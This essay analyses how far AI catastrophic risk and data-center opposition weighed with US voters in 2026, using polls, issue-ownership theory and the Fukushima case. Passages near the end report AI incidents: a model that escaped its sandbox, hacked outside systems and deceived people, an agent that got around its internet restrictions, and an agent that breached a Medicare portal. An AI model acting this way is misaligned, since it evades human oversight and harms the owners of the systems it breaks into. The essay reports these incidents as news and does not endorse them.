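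Bryson Gillette's survey, taken a few weeks before the election, probably comes closest to measuring how much the issue weighs in the vote, though it asked about superintelligence rather than data centers. Mousicos covered it under a headline saying that superintelligent AI could affect how people voted. But a survey about one subject cannot show how that subject ranks against others, such as the price of food, and the issues people expect to influence them may not do so when they vote.

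The share of Americans who voted on catastrophic risk in 2026 is unknown, but indirect evidence suggests that it was small, probably well below 3 percent. The pace of AI development ranked in the bottom half of Third Way's list of worries. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups complained that data centers were "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same webinar that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. This is a kind of fear about control, but it is very different from wanting to ban superintelligence.

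Politicians act on what they believe voters care about, and those beliefs may be wrong. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in April about which issues would be among voters' top three. Inflation was chosen by 93 percent, AI and data centers by 6 percent, and voting rights and protecting democracy by 5 percent. But 23 percent of voters named protecting democracy in CNBC's October survey, so staff can badly underestimate an issue.

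### Issue publics

A share of 3 percent isn't unusual for a single issue. In *Government Policy and Citizen Passion*, Jon Krosnick (1990) argued that the American public consists largely of many small issue publics, and that most citizens belong to very few. He identified members by asking how important an issue was to them personally. Their opinions on it were more stable than other people's and harder to change. They also saw bigger differences between the candidates on the issue, and it affected their choice of candidate much more.

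Krosnick traced the importance people attach to an issue to self-interest, identification with a group and deeply held values. The neighbors of a planned data center have an obvious self-interest in stopping it. Human extinction would affect everyone about equally, so an issue public for catastrophic risk probably has to rely more on values and group identification.

A promise to pause AI could lose votes, as the promise of Sunday swimming did, if its few opponents care much more about it than its supporters do. In Verasight's 2025 poll, 67 percent favored a pause and 16 percent opposed one. If one supporter in 100 and one opponent in 20 chose a candidate on that basis, a candidate who promised a pause would gain 0.67 percent of the electorate and lose 0.8 percent, even though supporters outnumber opponents about four to one.

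In this example, the promise hurts her only if opponents are more than about 4.2 times (67 divided by 16) as likely as supporters to vote on the issue. That could happen if many opponents work in the industry or own shares in it. Verasight's figures don't suggest this, since about half of the supporters held their view strongly and only about a third of the opponents did. But Verasight didn't ask respondents how much a pause would affect their vote.

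### What a small group is worth

A short formula turns these ideas into votes:

gain in lead = d × (x − y)

Here *d* is the share of voters for whom the issue is decisive, *x* is the proportion of them who vote for the candidate, and *y* is the proportion who vote for her rival. If the issue is decisive for 3 percent of voters and they split 70 to 30 in her favor, the gain is 0.03 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

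Suppose 3,000 of the 100,000 voters in a race decide on the issue. Without it, they would have split evenly, and the candidate would have lost by 49,500 votes to 50,500. If 2,100 of them vote for her instead of 1,500, she wins by 50,100 to 49,900. The margin shifts by 1.2 points, which is enough to overturn a deficit of 1 point but not one of 2.

The result is quite sensitive to the assumption that the 3,000 would otherwise have split evenly. If they would have divided 70 to 30 anyway, because most already belonged to her party, the issue gains her nothing. If instead all 3,000 switch sides over the issue, 2,100 to her and 900 away from her, her lead improves by 2.4 points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If the 3,000 would otherwise have stayed at home, and they split 70 to 30, each adds only one vote and the gain is back to about 1.2 points.

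With the even split, the gain in percentage points for other values is:

| Share for whom the issue is decisive | Split 60 to 40 | Split 70 to 30 | Split 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Most contests in 2026 were not close enough for 1.2 points to matter. Democrats led by 52 to 45 in the national preference for Congress, according to 41NBC's *Trump approval at 40% in NBC News poll ahead of midterms* (2026). If the voters for whom an issue was decisive split 70 to 30, they would have to make up 17.5 percent of the electorate to cancel that lead. They would have to make up 12.5 percent to cancel the Democrat's lead of about 5 points in the Ohio Senate race, as counted in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). In Mississippi, though, dozens of votes separated the Senate candidates on the morning after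 the election, and an issue public of almost any size could have decided the result.

The formula also shows why the exit poll's 56 percent cannot be used as *d*. A 70 to 30 split among that many people would be worth 22.4 points, more than three times the Democrats' lead in the NBC poll. For the lead to be that small, prices, corruption and an unpopular president would together have had to help the Republicans.

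### When both candidates agree

The split of 70 to 30 depends on voters seeing a difference between the candidates, the third condition from *The American Voter*. If they see none, *x* equals *y* and the gain is zero, however large *d* is. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reported that candidates of both parties advertised against data centers in 2026, so the issue came close to failing that condition. Reason suggests this is why Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising gained no advantage and tended to do worse than those who didn't.

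Voters may still trust one party more. Hart Research's exit poll for Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). If the 3 percent for whom the issue is decisive split by the same margin, Democrats would gain about 0.6 points (0.03 × 0.21). That is half of the earlier figure, and it relies on a poll conducted for a group with an interest in the result. People who care most about data centers might also split differently from battleground voters in general.

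A candidate whose rival promises a pause may be able to win back some of these voters without matching her promise in full. If he promises strict safety standards instead, a 70 to 30 split might narrow to 60 to 40, which would cut her gain from 1.2 points to 0.6.

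## What raises an issue's importance to voters

Many voters believe AI could be catastrophic but do not consider it a top issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of the sample held the belief without ranking the issue, and about 2 percent did both. The other 4 percent who ranked AI as a top issue did not call extinction likely, so most voters who already prioritize AI seem to be worried about something else.

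Other issues have become central to an election, sometimes within weeks, after a disaster or after people began to feel the harm in their own lives. Campaigners on AI catastrophe have mostly relied on warnings, which have a weaker record of making an issue important to voters.

### Disasters and fading attention

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful, visible event that draws public attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the 1990s, used the term more narrowly. By his definition, the event must be rare, it must do harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, and the harm must fall on a particular place or group. The public must also learn of the event at about the same time as officials, which leaves officials little time to play it down.

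Birkland also found that a disaster has more political effect when an organized group already wants change and can use the disaster as an argument. Environmental groups did this after oil spills. There was no comparable lobby for hurricanes, and hurricanes led to much less policy debate.

Anthony Downs, the economist whose theory of party competition Stokes criticized, described in 1972 how attention fades. His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

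1. The problem exists and may alarm experts, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that someone can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realize what a solution would cost, including what it would cost them.
4. Interest falls as people become discouraged or bored, and some other issue reaches stage 2.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though the laws and agencies that people created in the meantime survive.

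Downs expected public attention to rise and then fade for problems that hurt only a minority, that arise from arrangements benefiting most people or a powerful few, and that are not exciting enough to hold an audience. AI catastrophe has the first two features, since it has hurt nobody so far and many people like using AI products. Whether it has the third is less clear, because films about it have drawn audiences for decades.

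### Fukushima and the German Greens

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan, and three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant melted down over the following days. Sixteen days after the earthquake, the wealthy and conservative German state of Baden-Württemberg held a parliamentary election. The Greens, a party with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, won 24.2 percent of the vote, up from 11.7 percent in 2006. Chancellor Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats fell from 44.2 to 39.0 percent and lost a state they had governed for 58 years. Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to lead a German state, in a coalition with the Social Democrats. *German Chancellor Angela Merkel Suffers Historic Defeat* (Baetz 2011), an Associated Press article, reported that politicians of all parties said Japan's nuclear crisis had overshadowed the vote.

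The Greens' doubling from 12 to 24 percent overstates the effect of the Fukushima accident because the baseline is an election five years earlier. The party was already polling at about 20 percent in February 2011, partly because of a long fight over a new railway station in Stuttgart. Compared with those polls, the accident added about 4 points.

That was probably still enough to change the government. OSW (2011), a think tank in Warsaw, cites an election-day survey that found 87,000 former CDU voters and 61,000 former voters of its ally, the Free Democrats, had switched to the Greens. They were about 3 percent of the 5 million people who voted. Because each switch took a vote from one coalition and gave it to the other, they shifted the margin by about 6 points. The Greens and Social Democrats finished 3 points ahead, so if at least half of the switchers moved because of Fukushima, the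 accident decided who governed.

The accident's consequences varied across Germany. In neighboring Rhineland-Palatinate, which voted on the same day, the Greens rose to 15.4 percent, according to AICGS's *A Green Future?* (2011). But the CDU made moderate gains there, according to the Martens Centre's *Regional elections in Germany*, and the Social Democrats stayed in power.

Goebel, Krekel, Tiefenbach and Ziebarth (2015) tried to isolate the effect of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident by comparing survey answers from before and after it in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In Germany, concern about the environment and support for the Greens rose. In Switzerland and the UK, green parties gained support only among people who lived close to a reactor. The accident had no visible effect on the election in New South Wales, Australia, held the day before Baden-Württemberg's. Crikey,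 an Australian news site, attributed the difference to nuclear power being a real issue in Germany.

Germans had several reasons to react more strongly. A majority already regarded nuclear power as inherently dangerous, according to Baetz, and AICGS mentions the deep scars left by the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Merkel's government had voted only months earlier to keep the country's reactors running longer. Voters who were suddenly afraid therefore had a recent decision to object to and a party that had opposed nuclear power for thirty years. Of the three conditions in *The American Voter*, the accident had to bring about only the second, that voters care about the issue, because the other two were already met.

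Merkel tried to remove the difference between the parties on nuclear power. She announced the shutdown of the oldest reactors days before the vote, according to World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state*. Her party, the CDU, lost anyway, though it might have done worse without the announcement.

Merkel's change of policy worked better over time. In June 2011 the national parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022. Goebel and his colleagues found that Germans then became less concerned about the environment, especially Green supporters and people who lived near the oldest plants. In the 2013 national election the Greens won 8.4 percent, less than in 2009, and Merkel's party had its best result since 1990. The accident moved opinion for perhaps a year or two, but Kretschmann governed Baden-Württemberg for more than a decade and the closures went ahead, which is broadly consistent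 with Downs's last stage.

The Argument's pollster, Lakshya Jain, expects a crisis to do something similar for AI. He compares it to the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Polls had shown that voters disliked the idea, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. The comparison is imperfect because the two parties had taken opposite sides on abortion for decades, so angry voters knew which one to punish. By contrast, Ortutay and Sanders reported that few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI. If an AI disaster had happened in 2026, the United States' position would have been more like that of New South Wales than that of Baden-Württemberg, though the parties might have taken sides quickly afterward.

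### A cost people can see

Data centers became an election issue without any disaster. A writer for Reason called them a practical non-issue as recently as 2025, which was true of national politics but not of the places where companies wanted to build. Local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025, more than in all previous quarters since 2023 combined, according to Data Center Watch, a monitoring project cited in *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025).

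In Lordstown, a village in northeast Ohio, a developer offered to build a $3.6 billion data center campus on 133 acres of industrial land. The surrounding region had lost 40 percent of its manufacturing jobs in two decades, and the developer promised millions of dollars in taxes and 120 permanent jobs paying over $84 an hour on average. The council president thought that was too few jobs for so much land. A 78-year-old retiree told the council that he couldn't afford a bigger electricity or water bill. According to the mayor, four council elections in November 2025 were decided by whether the candidates opposed such projects.

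In the same month, Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey after promising to protect households from higher power prices driven by data centers. Electricity prices rose 6.9 percent in 2025, and data centers accounted for about 40 percent of the growth in demand, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026). These figures don't show how much of the price rise data centers caused, since prices also depend on fuel costs and spending on the grid. But households see only the total on their bills, and by then politicians were blaming data centers for the increase.

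In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked people who opposed a local data center about three possible reasons, all about local effects. Electricity costs were part of the reason for 72 percent, water use for 64 percent and noise for 41 percent, according to Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026). The list did not include fear of what the AI might do, so the poll cannot show how many opponents had that concern.

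Polls from about the same time found very different levels of opposition to local data centers. Quinnipiac found 65 percent against one in their community. Gallup found seven in ten against one in their area, far more than opposed a nuclear power plant, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). The University of Pennsylvania's policy center found only 49 percent opposed, mainly because it let people say they neither supported nor opposed one, which 30 percent did. A difference between one pollster's figure from March and another's from August may therefore come from the questions asked rather than a change in opinion.

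The Pennsylvania survey is the best evidence of change, because mostly the same people answered it both times. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposition rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July, and strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 percent. Among the 1,241 people who took part both times, opposition rose by 12.5 points, so a change in who responded can't explain the increase.

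Heatmap, a climate news outlet, commissioned surveys in the summers of 2025 and 2026. Between the two, the share strongly supporting a nearby data center fell from 13 to 4 percent, TechRadar (2026) reported. In the second survey, 75 percent were opposed, most of them strongly, according to Common Dreams.

Politicians followed public opinion on data centers. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had supported data center projects. In July 2026, 56 percent of voters approved of his overall performance, but only 24 percent approved of his handling of data centers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In August he announced what he called the strictest guardrails in the nation. He and his Republican opponent each ran advertisements attacking the other's past support for the projects.

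Opposition to data centers grew quickly partly because almost nobody argued back. Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the Pennsylvania survey, observed in WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* that driverless cars have both supporters and opponents, whereas data centers have few advocates beyond the AI companies. Opponents could also act on their anger, because local councils vote on specific projects at scheduled meetings.

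Concern about data centers may last longer than Downs's cycle would predict. In his third and fourth stages, people discover what they would have to give up for a solution and then lose interest. Turning down a data center costs most neighbors little beyond forgone tax revenue, and they are reminded of the problem by their monthly electricity bills. Campaigners for an AI pause may find it harder to sustain interest, because a pause would affect products people already use and people have no similar regular reminder of the risk.

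### What warnings do

Experiments show that warnings about AI catastrophe change people's beliefs a little. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group read five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI threatening humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

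The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating. The researchers tested 69 hypotheses, and about three or four would look significant by luck alone at the usual 5 percent threshold, so "significant" in the table means significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

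| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28, significant | Not measured | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 10 | Not measured | Not measured | +0.31, not significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18, significant | Not measured | +0.12, not significant |
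| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not measured | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

An increase of 0.25 on the first scale is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step. The effect of reading five headlines was real but small, and the researchers did not report whether it lasted or affected anyone's vote. Whichever headlines people read, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They also rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took "existential" literally.

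A longer and more personal warning may do more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at Harvard before and after Nate Soares spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answered objections. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or something similar rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People who knew little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs. The study had no control group, its participants had chosen to attend the talk, and the speaker was one of its two researchers. It shows that a sympathetic audience can become more worried in an hour, but the voters who decide elections are probably less sympathetic.

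Existential risk ranked last of six themes when Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would move Americans to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they showed 1,063 people four messages at a time, from a set of 18, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Existential risk did best among 18-to-24-year-olds, but even there it ranked fourth.

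Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest people. AI catastrophic risk includes misuse, so voters who aren't worried about rogue AI may still worry about a terrorist using a chatbot. Similarly, in Quinnipiac's September poll, more people feared humans using AI to do harm than feared autonomous AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for an organization that wants to mobilize the public on AI, argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to dangers they can connect with their own lives. Their experiment did not test these explanations. It also only ranked messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message may persuade people. Focus group participants cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility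 rather than a political matter.

### Who gives the warning

Researchers and the heads of AI companies have warned that AI could cause human extinction since 2023, when hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout this period. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in late August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

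Warnings from AI company executives may not persuade conservatives, even though the executives have a financial reason to keep quiet. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a July test in which groups of conservatives and liberals gave their reactions as they listened to arguments for AI safety rules. Liberals found an argument citing the warnings of Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Distrust may be part of the reason. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 24 percent of Americans had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 percent had none.

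Citing experts in general can also backfire. In an informal online test of eleven arguments for AI risk on about 500 Americans, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the danger. The argument included an expert estimate of around 5 percent, and many participants had started with a higher number.

For its second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which a company tests software. The model then hacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and deceived people. Most participants had never heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect, including on conservatives, who had previously dismissed such dangers as speculation.

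Engagious gives no figures, though, and it also changed other parts of the script. For instance, the new version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped a weak argument about AI making people dumber. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the story. The improvement does fit the search data, in which people responded to something that had happened and largely ignored predictions.

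### The AI incidents of 2026

More such stories had appeared by autumn. On 28 September, OpenAI stopped training its strongest systems after an agent, an AI that acts on its own, got around restrictions on its internet access, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Pauses Training Of Its Most Capable Models* (2026). Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported in November that another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare portal in June and that the company did not tell the government until September.

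If these incidents had affected voters as Fukushima did in Germany, polls from late September should show a jump in concern. Quinnipiac's question about harm in people's daily lives showed none, but a breached database on another continent does not change respondents' daily lives. The poll's question about the threat to human survival would be a better test, but there is no earlier result to compare it with. Quinnipiac published the poll two days after the news of OpenAI's pause, so most or all of the interviews probably took place too early to capture the reaction.

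Opinion about AI goes up and down without any disaster. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. An incident would have to move opinion by more than these swings of 8 or 9 points for a yearly poll to detect its effect with any confidence.

The incidents also lacked much of what Birkland thought makes an event focus attention. No deaths from them have been disclosed. They harmed computer systems rather than a town that television crews could visit. In the Medicare case, the public learned of the breach months after it happened, from officials who had only just found out. In November, very few voters still named AI as decisive.

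The incidents may deserve more weight as political events. Before 2026, campaigners who warned of AI escaping human control had to rely on predictions, which opponents could call science fiction. Now they can describe an escape that happened. The Engagious groups suggest that this helps with skeptical audiences, but only after someone tells them about it. Unlike a nuclear accident, which reaches every household through the news, this story seems to need a funded campaign to spread it.

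### From data centers to catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues think anger about data centers could help people who campaign on catastrophic risk by making voters suspicious of the whole industry. They argue that the public sees AI less as a problem in itself than as one of several forces making life harder, and that mobilizing people about jobs and children would create pressure for rules that also reduce larger risks. Noah Daponte-Smith of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, similarly told GZERO Media that AI would be "background music" to economic worries in 2026. Engagious built its script on this idea, starting with jobs, data centers and harm to children before turning to catastrophe.

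The AI Policy Institute's experiment provides some evidence for this view, because support for a local data center ban fell 19 points when the alternative included protections. Some opponents must therefore care about more than noise and water, but the protections covered safety, security and jobs together, and job security may account for most of the drop.

The strongest evidence that opposition to data centers does not carry over to views of AI comes from an Annenberg Public Policy Center panel. Over four months, opposition to local data centers rose by 12.5 percentage points among panel members. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell by 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points, also too small a change to be sure of.

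The people who expect AI to harm the country are also partly different from those who oppose a data center nearby. Among people who had never used AI, 54 percent expected harm and 64 percent opposed a nearby data center. Among heavy users, only 29 percent expected harm, but 60 percent still opposed a data center.

Nobody seems to have confirmed the opposite worry either, that everyday complaints crowd out fear of catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi are sometimes quoted on this point, but they tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, and found no consistent sign that it does. Whether talk of electricity bills distracts people from catastrophe is a separate question. In polls, many voters report both worries at once.

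Politicians can take up only a few issues at a time, because candidates have limited advertising time and legislatures have limited weeks in session. A politician who has promised lower electricity bills and stricter zoning has addressed most of the demands of data center opponents without taking a position on what the AI systems running there may do. Campaigners for a pause in AI development might not mind, since companies need data centers to train more powerful systems and every blocked project slows that down. But if one county rejects a project, the company can still build in the next one, and the voters who won may then lose interest.

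## Which party voters trust on an issue

Parties have limited time and money for campaigning, so each prefers to talk about issues on which voters already trust it. American voters have long tended to trust Democrats more on health care and education, and Republicans more on crime and national defense. On AI, neither party had more than a slight lead in the national polls of 2026.

### How parties use the issues they own

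Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie studied elections in 23 democracies for their 1983 book *Explaining and Predicting Elections*. They argued that parties rarely debate each other directly. Each party emphasizes the subjects that favor it and neglects the others, so the election result depends a good deal on which subjects voters have in mind when they vote.

*Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (Petrocik, 1996) applied this idea to American presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. It compared the problems that candidates emphasized, according to news reports, with the problems that voters named in their own words and with how people voted. The candidates emphasized different problems, and election results followed voters' concerns. Those concerns affected individual votes even after controlling for the standard predictors of voting.

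A campaign can win votes without changing anyone's opinion of the parties if it changes which issue voters think matters most. In a hypothetical city of 1,000 voters, half think schools are the biggest problem and half think crime is. Party A wins 60 percent of the schools voters and Party B wins 60 percent of the crime voters, so each party gets 500 votes. Party A then runs advertisements that persuade 100 crime voters that schools matter more, and these voters split the same way as the other schools voters. Party A now gets 60 percent of the 600 schools voters and 40 percent of the 400 crime voters, and wins with 520 votes.

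Petrocik's case study was the 1980 election, in which Ronald Reagan beat President Jimmy Carter by almost 10 points. Inflation was above 12 percent and unemployment above 7 percent, and by election day Iran had held American hostages for exactly a year. Carter tried to turn attention to subjects that suited him better, such as Medicare and the danger of nuclear war. Reagan asked voters whether they were better off than they had been four years earlier.

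Neither party permanently owned unemployment or the safety of Americans abroad, but Reagan could blame Carter for both because Carter was president. *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000* (Petrocik et al., 2003) calls subjects like these performance issues, a category that includes the economy, the conduct of officials and the country's security. Events can give either party a temporary advantage on these issues. The advantage can end when conditions improve or when the party that gained from it takes office and gets the blame itself.

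### Being known for an issue and being trusted with it

Voters can think of one party first on an issue but prefer to put another in charge of it. Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012), in *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*, measured association and competence separately around Belgium's 2009 elections. To measure association, they asked people which party came to mind spontaneously on an issue, even if they preferred another party's position, and for competence they asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how suitable each party was to deal with it.

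In an online panel of 6,624 Flemish voters, 95 percent associated the environment with the Greens, but only 59 percent gave the Greens the top rating for dealing with it. The Liberals got a top rating from 35 percent and the Christian Democrats from 28 percent, as people could rate parties equally. The panel was not representative, but in a representative survey 87 percent of Flemish voters and 85 percent of French-speaking voters thought of the Greens first on the environment.

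People were more likely to vote for a party they considered competent on an issue, whether or not they cared much about the issue. Being associated with an issue helped a party only among voters who thought the issue important, and even then only slightly. The researchers estimate that a voter who rates an issue very important has about 1.27 times the odds of voting for the party she associates with it, which would raise a 20 percent chance to about 24 percent.

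Éric Bélanger and Bonnie Meguid found a similar pattern in Canada's 1997 and 2000 federal elections. Their 2008 article reported that issue ownership affected the votes only of people who thought the issue was important. This fits the formula based on Meier and Campbell's work, in which the difference between the candidates has no effect if the voter gives the issue no weight. A party could therefore earn a good reputation on AI but gain very few votes from it if few voters think the issue is important.

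Competence is also hard to measure, because people tend to think the party they like is good at everything. In the Belgian panel, ratings of competence correlated strongly (0.68) with how much people liked the party's ideas in general, while association had almost no correlation with it. Most American polls on AI measure perceived competence, so a party that leads on AI in one of them may just be more popular that month.

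### How a party wins or loses an issue

Patrick Egan's 2013 book *Partisan Priorities* found that parties in the United States own the issues they prioritize. When they held power, they passed more laws and spent more money on those issues. The book found little support for the explanations that a party owns an issue because it does a better job or has more popular policies. Conditions did not reliably improve faster under the party that owned an issue, and the public did not reliably prefer its policies.

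Petrocik had similarly traced these reputations to "a history of attention, initiative, and innovation", in a passage that Walgrave and colleagues quote. Egan found that parties in power paid less attention to public opinion on the issues they owned than on others, probably because their activists care most about those issues and voters already trust the party on them. If he is right, a party that came to own AI safety would work on it a great deal but might not adopt the policies most voters want.

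Sometimes a party campaigns on an issue that its rival owns, which political scientists call trespassing. Republicans owned crime in the early 1990s. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, ran for president as a supporter of the death penalty, and in 1994 he signed a law to put 100,000 more police officers on the streets. The political scientist David Holian argued in 2004 that Clinton had neutralized the Republican advantage. Trespassing can work even if voters still prefer the rival party on the issue, as long as they stop voting against the trespasser because of it.

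Experiments suggest that campaigning rarely lets a party take over an issue that voters associate with another party. In *Steal me if you can!*, Tresch, Lefevere and Walgrave (2015) showed campaign messages to people in Belgium and found no such takeover. Messages could strengthen voters' association of a party with its own issues, but only briefly, and only if that association was not already very strong. Voters' judgments of a party's competence on an issue may be easier to change. *The (in)stability of voters’ perceptions* describes a common view that these judgments are less stable than associations, and adds that individual voters' judgments of ownership vary a lot.

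No party already has voters' trust on AI, so a party should find it easier to win that trust than Clinton did on crime. But if parties earn their reputations through years of attention to an issue, one campaign won't be enough. Egan's findings suggest that a party that holds office and passes laws about AI has an advantage over one that only advertises about it.

### Party trust on AI in 2026

Three national polls asked which party was better on AI. NBC News asked in March (The Washington Times, 2026), Fox News in April (Balara, 2026), and AP-NORC in September (Labow). Hart Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked only about AI data centers, in its post-election survey for Climate Power (NJTODAY.NEWS).

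| Poll | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Neither party, or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, in The Washington Times | 27 February–3 March; 1,000 registered voters | 19% | 20% | 33% both inadequate, 24% little difference |
| Fox News, in Balara | 17–20 April; 1,001 registered voters | 51% | 46% | Not reported |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | 23% | 21% | 39% neither |
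| Hart Research, in NJTODAY.NEWS | After the election; battleground voters, on data centers only | 21 points ahead | | Not reported |

The share of voters who trusted the Democrats on AI was more than twice as high in the Fox News poll as in AP-NORC's. The main difference between the polls is that almost everyone in the Fox News poll picked a party, while AP-NORC's respondents could say they trusted neither. Respondents who must choose will often fall back on the party they usually vote for.

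Suppose 100 people take a poll, and 20 trust the Democrats on AI, 20 trust the Republicans and 60 trust neither. If the pollster makes those 60 choose, they go by their general party preference, and 33 pick the Democrats and 27 the Republicans. The result, 53 to 47, looks like a Democratic advantage on AI, although the people who trusted either party on AI split evenly.

Something like this may explain the Fox News figures. Democrats led by 5 points on AI there, within the margin of error, and by 7 points in NBC's October poll on control of Congress. The two polls are six months apart, but they don't show Democrats doing better on AI than in general. Among people in the AP-NORC poll who picked a party, Democrats lead by 52 to 48, so the polls agree more than they seem to.

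The Fox News question resembles the choice on election day, when a voter usually has to pick between a Democrat and a Republican. The "neither" option shows how many people a party might still win over, although some of the 39 percent probably distrust both parties on every subject.

Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI did not automatically become trust in the Democrats. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Only 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, so at least 44 percent disapproved of Trump on AI without preferring the Democrats. In 1980, by contrast, many people who blamed Carter for inflation were ready to believe that a Republican would do better, which helped Reagan.

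### Why a lead on data centers might not carry over

The Hart Research figure is much larger than the others. Climate Power reported that neither party led on data centers in August, so Democrats built their lead during the campaign. Battleground voters also said, by 56 to 20 percent, that Trump and the Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people. Climate Power chose which results to publish, but a 21-point lead in competitive districts is hard to explain by party preference alone.

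The Democrats' lead may be a temporary result of the Republicans' record in office, as Reagan's was of Carter's. Voters in the survey blamed data centers more than anything else for higher energy prices, and Republicans held the White House while prices rose. At least 14 sitting Democratic governors have since acted on data centers or proposed rules for them, and nine newly elected ones have promised to. If bills keep rising in their states, voters may blame the governors.

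Data centers and catastrophic risk also draw on different party reputations. Keeping power bills down and protecting local water are close to consumer and environmental protection, on which Democrats already have a good reputation. Preventing a terrorist from using AI to make a biological weapon is a national security issue, and voters have more often trusted Republicans on national security. Losing control of an AI system doesn't closely resemble either kind of issue. A party might present it as a failure to regulate big companies or as a threat to the country, and the choice would affect which party had the advantage.

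None of the four polls included a question about whom voters trust to prevent a catastrophe. The closest was AP-NORC's question about AI in general, on which Democrats led by 2 points. AP-NORC interviewed people in September, when researchers' warnings about extinction were in the news. By then both parties had spent months advertising about data centers, so any advantage Democrats were gaining on that issue had not carried over much to AI in general.

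Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority. This makes it a valence issue, where voters share a goal and the parties differ mainly in how much voters trust them to achieve it.

### The Republican bid

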